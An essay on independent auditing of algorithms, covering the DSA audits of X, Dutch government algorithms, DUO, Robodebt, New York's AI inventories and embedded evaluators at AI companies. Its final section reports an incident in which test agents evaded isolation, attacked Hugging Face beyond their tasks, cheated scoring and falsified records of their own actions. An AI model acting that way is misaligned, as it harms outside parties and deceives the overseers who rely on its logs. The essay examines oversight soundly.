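The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their systems create, explain how they recommend content, keep a public repository of adverts and give researchers access to data. Article 37 requires an independent audit of their compliance with all these duties at least once a year.

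The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The Act's safeguards resemble those in financial auditing. The fee may not depend on the result, the same firm may not audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and it may not sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The consulting firm FTI wrote the *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) for X, formerly Twitter. FTI declared that it had not performed such audits for X for more than ten years, a limit no auditor could have reached by 2024 because the Act dates from 2022. It also declared that the staff on the audit had not worked on any X matter in the previous twelve months, but this statement does not cover the rest of the firm.

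For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires recommendations "to achieve compliance" whenever the opinion is not "positive". This makes "positive with comments" ambiguous, because it sounds like a pass but the company apparently still has something to do before it complies.

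The auditor must reach its opinion with "a reasonable level of assurance", which FTI took to mean comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that traditional auditing firms could bring habits that weaken the law. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three such firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

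#### The first two rounds

Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024 and the second a year later. According to the Dutch IT-auditing magazine Compact (2026), every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. The second round covered 23 services. Of these, 19 received negative opinions, though two audits were not published with the rest. KPMG (2026) counted the opinions on individual duties.

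| Opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The magazine's count is compatible with KPMG's, although it looks much harsher. Each audit covers dozens of duties, so nearly every platform can fail at least one even if most opinions are positive.

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, described the change as a steady improvement. Some of the change may come from auditors giving fewer opinions. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures evidently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors had withheld five of every eleven negative opinions in the first round, the negative share would have been about 6% instead of 11%, with no change in the platforms.

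Many of the positive opinions also rest on limited tests. Albert read all 19 first-round reports on the duties to assess and reduce risks, and found that most auditors checked whether a process and its paperwork existed. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do one, but did not judge whether a particular launch had already required one. They addressed this duty much as the DNA laboratories addressed sensitivity.

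### X's advertising repository, examined twice

The repository of adverts required by Article 39 of the Act is unusually useful for testing an audit, because the duty is concrete and both FTI and the European Commission examined how X met it over much of the same period. The repository must be reliable, searchable by several criteria, and open to automated queries through an application programming interface (API). It must include every advert until a year after it last ran. Outside auditors could also use it to study adverts they had not bought themselves.

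FTI worked from March to August 2024 and audited the twelve months to 23 August. The European Commission ran tests in the first half of 2024, sent X its preliminary findings in July, and ruled against the company in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It fined X €120 million for this breach and two others.

| | FTI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | One country at a time, by the advertiser's exact handle; too hard for the average user | One advertiser in one country at a time; no search by content or target group |
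| API | Test failed | Repeated tests failed |
| Waiting time | Not mentioned | At least 3 minutes 20 seconds per search |
| Contents | Every required item present in the results | Many adverts missing; a link in place of each advert's content |
| Verdict | "Positive with comments" on the tool, "positive" on its contents | Breach of Article 39 |

#### The same failure, two verdicts

FTI and the Commission drew different conclusions about the API from similar test results. FTI held every type of account but received an error message that its account lacked access, and the Commission's staff received a similar message. FTI acknowledged that it had not reached reasonable assurance on this point, but said it was satisfied that X was "compliant with this obligation overall". The Commission considered the failed test enough on its own to indicate a breach.

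X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission's preliminary findings. CheckFirst, a research company, had told X in November 2023 that the API did not work. FTI's report does not give the date of FTI's test, so the test could have taken place before the fix.

FTI and the Commission also made much the same observations about the search tool. FTI recommended allowing searches across several countries, while the Commission held that the law already required far more. X argued that the Act requires a search by several criteria without naming them, and that its tool offered three. The Commission replied that users must be able to search by most of the information the repository has to contain. This disagreement is about law, and X's reading is not absurd, so an auditor with no official guidance on the point might reasonably hesitate to fail a client over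 it.

Auditors have to state the criteria and the threshold they used for each duty. In the section meant for these, FTI listed its sources of information, such as interviews and written statements from X, and gave no threshold. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* calls the criteria in the first round "hollow" and concludes that auditors did not want to interpret the Act. Without clear criteria, an auditor's opinion can contradict its findings. On adverts that X had removed, FTI wrote that it "must find the solution non-compliant based on fact", but gave the opinion "positive with comments".

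#### Adverts that a search does not return

The tests of the repository's contents did differ. FTI ran searches and checked that each result contained the required items. This method can't detect missing adverts, because they don't appear in the results. Financial auditors looking for unrecorded sales start from delivery records for the same reason.

A researcher at a Paris institute started instead with 31,362 adverts that 151 volunteers in France had seen. Of a random sample of 250, only 58% appeared in the repository. X objected that the sample was small, limited to France and taken soon after the law came into force. The sampling error is only about six percentage points either way, so the sample size is not much of a problem. The volunteers may not have seen typical adverts, but in a separate sample of 11,045 adverts from large advertisers, 52% were in the repository.

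An audit's result can also depend on the age of the adverts tested. Mozilla and CheckFirst looked up ten adverts the day after one user saw them, and X cited their study as proof that its repository was accurate. The European Commission found evidence that adverts disappeared from the repository later. In May 2024, a search for one large advertiser in Germany returned more than 260 adverts. In June, a search for the same period returned none, although some of the adverts were still less than a year old. An auditor who tested only recent adverts could honestly have reported that the repository was complete.

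The Commission also found that the tool delivered each report only after the user's browser had checked 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether it was ready. When the Commission's staff ran the 100 checks faster, the report arrived in about 15 seconds. X denied slowing the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture. At the normal speed, a researcher who wanted reports on 200 advertisers in each of the 27 EU countries would have had to wait 300 hours.

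FTI and the Commission even gave different reasons for the size of the same file. X offered a separate download of commercial posts by users, such as paid endorsements. FTI thought the file was large because X kept old data, and recommended deleting some of it. The Commission found that every entry in the 13-gigabyte file seemed to appear at least 57 times. Removing the duplicates would have shrunk it by about 98% without deleting any information.

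#### Researchers' access to data

FTI gave a "positive" opinion on researchers' access to public data. It wrote that X had provided no documented evidence, and that this was acceptable because no authority had yet made a request, but this duty concerns researchers who apply directly to X. The same sentences appear under several neighbouring duties, where they make more sense, so someone may have copied them. Elsewhere in the same entry, FTI wrote that it had reviewed evidence of researchers' applications and had seen no unreasonable refusals.

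The Commission interviewed researchers and found a breach. Until November 2023, X's only free route to access was an email address that it had not advertised for that purpose, and paid access on a useful scale cost $5,000 a month. Complaints continued after X introduced an application form. *X/Twitter*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, reports that X rejected the group's October 2025 request in December without further justification.

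### Audits during an investigation

According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks, which makes it doubtful that FTI was lenient with a paying client. Missing criteria and limited testing explain its verdict on the repository at least as well as leniency would.

X used the audit in two incompatible ways. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on the repository because the European Commission was investigating and might disagree with the auditor. When the Commission found fault, X cited FTI's favourable opinion in its defence. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit at face value.

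For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO (2025), which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and that X wanted an auditor who would stay silent. The switch fits the laboratory finding that firms prefer lenient auditors, but a single case can't establish a motive. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require companies to do so.

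The industry group's argument is a fair reason for an auditor to be modest about its verdict, but not a good reason to leave out what it observed. FTI's opinion on the repository was too generous, yet the Commission used two of FTI's observations, the failed API test and the difficulty of searching, as evidence against X. An auditor could publish such test results during an investigation and leave the verdict to the Commission.

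## Inspections by public auditors and ombudsmen

Courts of audit and ombudsmen do not depend on the auditee for payment or access, but the auditee usually still supplies most of their evidence. The cases below, from the Netherlands, Australia and New York, give some idea of how much this matters. They are not a random sample, and two are well known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often public inspections fail.

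### Nine Dutch government algorithms

When the Netherlands Court of Audit began examining algorithms, the Dutch government had no common set of minimum requirements for them. The Court wrote its own in consultation with government organisations and introduced the resulting framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It then applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

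The Court picked algorithms that were in current use, affected citizens or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex systems from different areas of government. Some only supported staff, while others made part of the decision. For example, the rent-allowance algorithm pays out on clear-cut applications automatically and sends unclear ones to an official.

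The faults the Court reported suggest that its requirements covered responsibility for the algorithm, checks for performance and bias, data protection, and computer security. Three algorithms met every requirement.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
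| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Office could not verify the results itself |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
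| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak computer security controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award rent allowance | Weak computer security controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak computer security controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An outsider with a customer account could not have discovered this.

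Most of these are faults in how an organisation manages its algorithm, not evidence that the algorithm treated anyone wrongly. The Court reported that the police did not check their forecasts for bias, which is different from finding that the forecasts were biased. Michael Power's complaint that auditors inspect controls instead of the work itself partly applies here. But controls matter. In the passport case, if the office can't test its supplier's software, it can't know whether the software rejects some groups' photographs more often. The Court could have gone further by testing the software on a varied set of faces, as *Gender Shades* did with commercial products.

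The Court relies on ministers and parliament to act on its recommendations. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The police and the migration service were less receptive. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had switched off one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

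Two years later the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The Court's nine careful inspections therefore covered a small part of the government's systems. Because the Court had looked for risky systems, the three passes out of nine can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms are sound.

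### How DUO chose which students to check

None of the nine algorithms belonged to DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. DUO was using a risk score at the time, and the government soon had to apologise for it.

Students who live away from their parents receive a grant that is about €2,000 a year larger, and some students claim it while living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how DUO looked for them between 2012 and 2023. A set of fixed rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. As PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* explains, vocational students, younger students and those living closer to their parents scored higher. Inspectors then visited students' homes and questioned neighbours.

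DUO did not record students' migration background, so the score could not use it. But students with a non-European migration background met the three criteria more often. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

Journalists reported in June 2023 that 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Students won one case in four.

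The 98% does not measure the score's bias, because several people made decisions after the score was calculated and before cases reached court. Suppose 30% of grant holders have a migration background, and the score flags them at twice the rate of other students. They would then make up 46% of the flagged students. If staff also choose them for visits at twice the rate, and inspectors find against them at twice the rate, their share of those who must repay rises to 77%. Each of the three steps doubles the disparity, so an auditor who tested only the score would miss two of the causes.

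There were signs of bias in these later stages at DUO. According to a 2024 report, people there had known since 2010 that staff mainly chose vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. A few years later, DUO also noticed "a certain bias" in the external inspectors' reports. It apparently acted on neither observation.

The minister stopped the risk profiling and had DUO select students at random. Random selection treats students equally. Unlike targeted checks, it also shows how common fraud is among students whom the risk profiling would not have selected.

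#### Four inquiries

Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* reports that the minister then engaged the accounting firm PwC, and that DUO engaged Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on algorithms. Both commissioned audits found indirect discrimination. The minister sent the reports to parliament on 1 March 2024 and apologised.

Neither client got a lenient report, which seems to conflict with the experiments on paid auditors. But journalists had already published the main finding and the minister had already stopped the profiling, so a favourable report would have convinced hardly anyone. The auditors also had evidence from outside DUO, because Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group-level figures on students' origins for five years between 2014 and 2022. Investigators had previously relied on surnames and estimates. The new figures suggested that the bias was, in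 the minister's words, "even more pronounced than we thought" (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024).

Erasmus Magazine's *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023) reported that the Dutch data protection authority had meanwhile opened its own inquiry and that the minister had promised it full access to documents. On 11 November 2024 the authority published its conclusion that DUO had broken EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). It found no objective justification for the criteria. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024), which DUO had not commissioned, called the profiling discrimination by race and socio-economic status.

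PwC had not examined individual cases, so its report could not show how many students had wrongly lost money. In November 2024 the government announced that it would repay more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million.

The public authority's legal powers probably made little difference to the basic finding, since journalists and commissioned auditors reached it first. Its main contribution was a ruling that DUO had broken the law. Legal powers also did not expose the problem sooner. For over a decade, public bodies could have asked DUO about its risk score, but there is no sign that any did.

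### Robodebt and the Australian Ombudsman

In Australia an inspector did ask, while the scheme was still running, and officials misled him.

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Recipients declared their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and compared the average with what the person had declared each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

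Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job, and so calculates that she failed to declare A$13,000. To clear herself, she has to find old payslips, in some cases from 2010.

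The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017 after receiving a large number of them. The office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) states that the office asked for relevant documents, including legal advice, under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act. The office started the inquiry on its own initiative and had no commercial tie to the government departments under investigation.

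#### What officials withheld

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, gives the best account of what happened. It put its findings about individual officials in a sealed chapter, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes at length.

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. When its deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017, she did not tell them about this advice. The department obtained further advice that year. The Royal Commission found that the further advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure.

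The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice in one document. The explanation that came with it made three false claims:

- The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had changed its plans for averaging after Social Services raised concerns in 2015.
- Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed a change in the law.
- The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

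The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 would have disproved the last claim, because they described the scheme the government later built. Officials deliberately withheld the instructions.

This case illustrates why the independence of evidence is separate from access to it. The Ombudsman obtained the most damaging legal advice in the affair, but not the one document needed to interpret it.

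In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence and key admissions made to the Commission could not be used in a criminal court. The Royal Commission had made a similar finding about another official, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared that official of corrupt conduct.

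#### Whose report was it?

Officials also worked on the Ombudsman's text. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) quotes an email in which one of them told colleagues that a request for comments was a chance to "effectively co-write the report", and suggested that the Ombudsman could copy and paste the department's material. Jason McNamara, a former senior official at Human Services, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman. The Commission showed him edits to the draft that appeared to play down the scheme's harmful effects.

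An auditor can properly show the auditee a draft, as happened in the pymetrics audit. The practice becomes dangerous when readers cannot see what changed. An inspector could avoid much of this danger by publishing the draft and the auditee's comments alongside the final report.

#### What the investigation missed

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 identified several flaws in the scheme but did not conclude that averaging was unlawful. The missing documents only partly explain this, because the investigators had already noticed the problem. Louise Macleod, then a senior assistant ombudsman, testified that her team had concerns about averaging and that she could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include them, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. Questions about legality appeared in a draft but not in the final version.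 InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn had doubts at the time about the department's legal advice and later thought he should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

The Royal Commission criticised Glenn for neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the commission's conclusion that the 2017 report's silence and lack of clarity gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the report found the system consistent with the law, so readers evidently took its failure to answer the legal question as a finding that the scheme was lawful.

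In Glenn's defence, officials had lied to his office about the point on which the legal question depended, and an ombudsman cannot strike down a scheme as a court can. He might well have decided differently if he had seen the 2014 instructions. But he knew the legal question was unresolved, and he could have written that.

Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had wrongly collected. The Ombudsman had examined the scheme a second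 time without exposing its illegality. The Royal Commission heavily criticised both inquiries, according to Groves (2025), a study of the office's role.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

The Royal Commission recommended giving the Ombudsman a further power in law to obtain information, modelled on one held by the Auditor-General, and giving department heads and staff a legal duty to use their "best endeavours" to assist an investigation. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* describes a bill to enact both. More modest recommendations included a log of communications between the Ombudsman and the department under investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman.

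A duty to assist should help when officials answer only the exact question they are asked. It will do less to stop an official who is prepared to lie, unless someone is likely to find out. A log would record how often officials tried to rewrite a report, but not which documents they had left out.

Lack of power was only part of the problem. Section 9 of the Ombudsman Act already allowed the office to compel documents by written notice, as well as request them. The AUSPUBLAW article *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) notes that the Ombudsman, unlike courts, could start investigations without waiting for a dispute, but took a passive approach once an investigation had begun. The current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, told the Royal Commission that he would use "the full suite of powers" where necessary.

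The two later commissions obtained far more from the same departments. The anti-corruption inquiry alone used compulsory notices and drew on thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses. This is some evidence that strong powers, used vigorously, produce more information. But officials also had less to protect by the time the Royal Commission began, because the scheme had ended and voters had replaced the government that ran it.

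The Ombudsman could also have relied less on the departments. The office had received many complaints from people with debts, and it could have taken a random sample of debts, asked the people concerned for their payslips, and calculated what each had actually earned in each fortnight. This check, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would have shown how often averaging produced false debts, but not whether averaging was legal. To determine that, the Ombudsman needed an outside lawyer, who could have read the Social Security Act without the department's help.

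### Tools that agencies do not list

Even an inspector with full legal powers has to know that a system exists before demanding its records. New York City has struggled with this for years.

In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City agencies governed their use of AI from 2019 to 2022. The audit sampled agencies including the police and the children's services administration. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that he concluded the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". His office later reviewed enforcement of the city's hiring law.

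A follow-up by DiNapoli's office, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city's technology office had not finished its rules for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Some risk assessments were voluntary.

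A 2022 city law requires agencies to report, for a yearly list, tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics to make or support decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies on the 2025 list, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The city's technology office pointed to the record number in its response to the Comptroller. The list alone can't show whether agencies are using more tools, reporting more of the tools they use, or both.

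New York State has a similar problem. Only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but an outsider can't tell which, as with employers who post no hiring audit.

It is also unclear which systems count as "AI tools". DUO's score was a short set of fixed rules, and Robodebt's central step was division by 26. Neither needed machine learning, so an official could leave either off a list of AI tools in good faith. A register meant to protect the public should probably cover every decision that a computer helps to make, whatever the method.

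An inspector can estimate how much a list leaves out by compiling a second one from a different source, such as purchasing contracts. Ecologists use the same method to count animals they cannot all catch. If $n_1$ tools are on the agencies' list, $n_2$ are on the inspector's, and $m$ are on both, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the inspector searches the contracts and finds 60 tools that the agencies should have reported, 40 of which are among the 86 on the official list. The agencies reported two-thirds of those 60 tools. If they reported the same share of all their tools, the 86 on the list suggest a total of about 129. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not make a tool more likely to be on the other. Large, expensive systems are probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total would be higher. The contracts would also miss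 software written by an agency's own staff.

The law now requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By August, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's plans. Complaints would give the office information that the agencies do not control, as they did for the Australian Ombudsman, but only from people who realise that a computer was involved.

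## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Public auditors can demand an agency's records, but the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable ones, have largely decided for themselves which outsiders to let in and what to show them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to giving outside evaluators much greater, "employee-like" access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman of OpenAI responded that month with a similar pledge. Such evaluators are called "embedded" because they work inside the company for weeks or months. They can examine models that are still in training or that only staff use.

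### The terms on paper

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, started work in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These are commissioned audits because the company chooses the evaluator, although METR and Transluce take no fee. The table compares two of the new arrangements with an investigation that METR led at OpenAI in the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face.

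| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, under METR's standing policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by models | Seven agreed questions about the agents, for dates that OpenAI set |
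| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | A handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Records that OpenAI supplied and talks with nine researchers; no use of the main model |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models | The investigators published, and could always describe their scope and terms |

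The details on Anthropic come partly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes for broader access in 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

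Apollo has six people and four months to test four claims about OpenAI's models, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two of the claims are that training did not reward "subversion" (covertly working against the developer's controls) and that the models have not attempted it during internal use. The design is sensible because each claim could turn out to be false, and readers will know in advance what would count as failure. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

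Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse models' internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent account of them.

#### Two clauses that could matter

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it didn't, and OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The clause protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also limits Apollo's use of such remarks, and hearing them is one of the main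 advantages of working in the building.

Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one such model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face or anyone else at risk.

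OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The pymetrics contract had a similar clause, with a 30-day limit. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, as long as the delay ends on a fixed date, whether or not the company has finished the fix.

### The Hugging Face investigation

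Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of cybersecurity problems to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Many of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face.

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is too narrow to cover this incident. They describe the METR-led investigation as the only external one. OpenAI invited the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

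METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of those joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Because of a flaw in the test, many had been given problems that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. Some also learned to make the record of their own actions show false results.

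The investigators were able to publish a detailed and unflattering account, but it covers mainly the agents and very little of the company. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how well the company had investigated, whether its planned repairs would work, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both fell outside the dates OpenAI set for the investigation.

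#### Where the evidence came from

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Each transcript recorded a single agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

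To test whether agents were still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Unlike FTI's searches of X's advertising repository, this check could detect omissions, because it started from the messages rather than the transcripts. A sample of 100 still leaves some doubt. If the investigators had traced 97 messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 99%. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check is better at detecting careless omissions than the removal of the same agents from both.

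The agents were another threat to the evidence. They had falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators noticed this only in small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. Auditors usually have to worry that the auditee will alter the records, but here the system under investigation could also alter them without the company's knowledge.

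The investigators could not read most of what they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model.

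This is the arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about, in which the auditor shares the blind spots of the system it audits. METR reports signs of this. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale grades an audit by its weakest evidence, so this one would probably score zero. That seems too harsh, because the investigators also read excerpts themselves and spot-checked the results. But they could have had another developer's model reread a sample of transcripts. A model with published weights could have done this on OpenAI's own computers, without the records leaving the company.

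### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

Outside evaluators' rights to publish have improved during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the breach, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI didn't use that right to change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

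Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the company no veto over METR's conclusions, but the company can still withhold the evidence for them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help rival developers.

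That is a legitimate reason, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions were important and to list the kinds of evidence affected. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

OpenAI redacted less from the Hugging Face report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

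METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement. These statements are useful and easy to provide. Readers can't verify them, but an evaluator that signs a false one risks its reputation, and readers also learn something if an evaluator isn't allowed to sign one.

### The case for working inside

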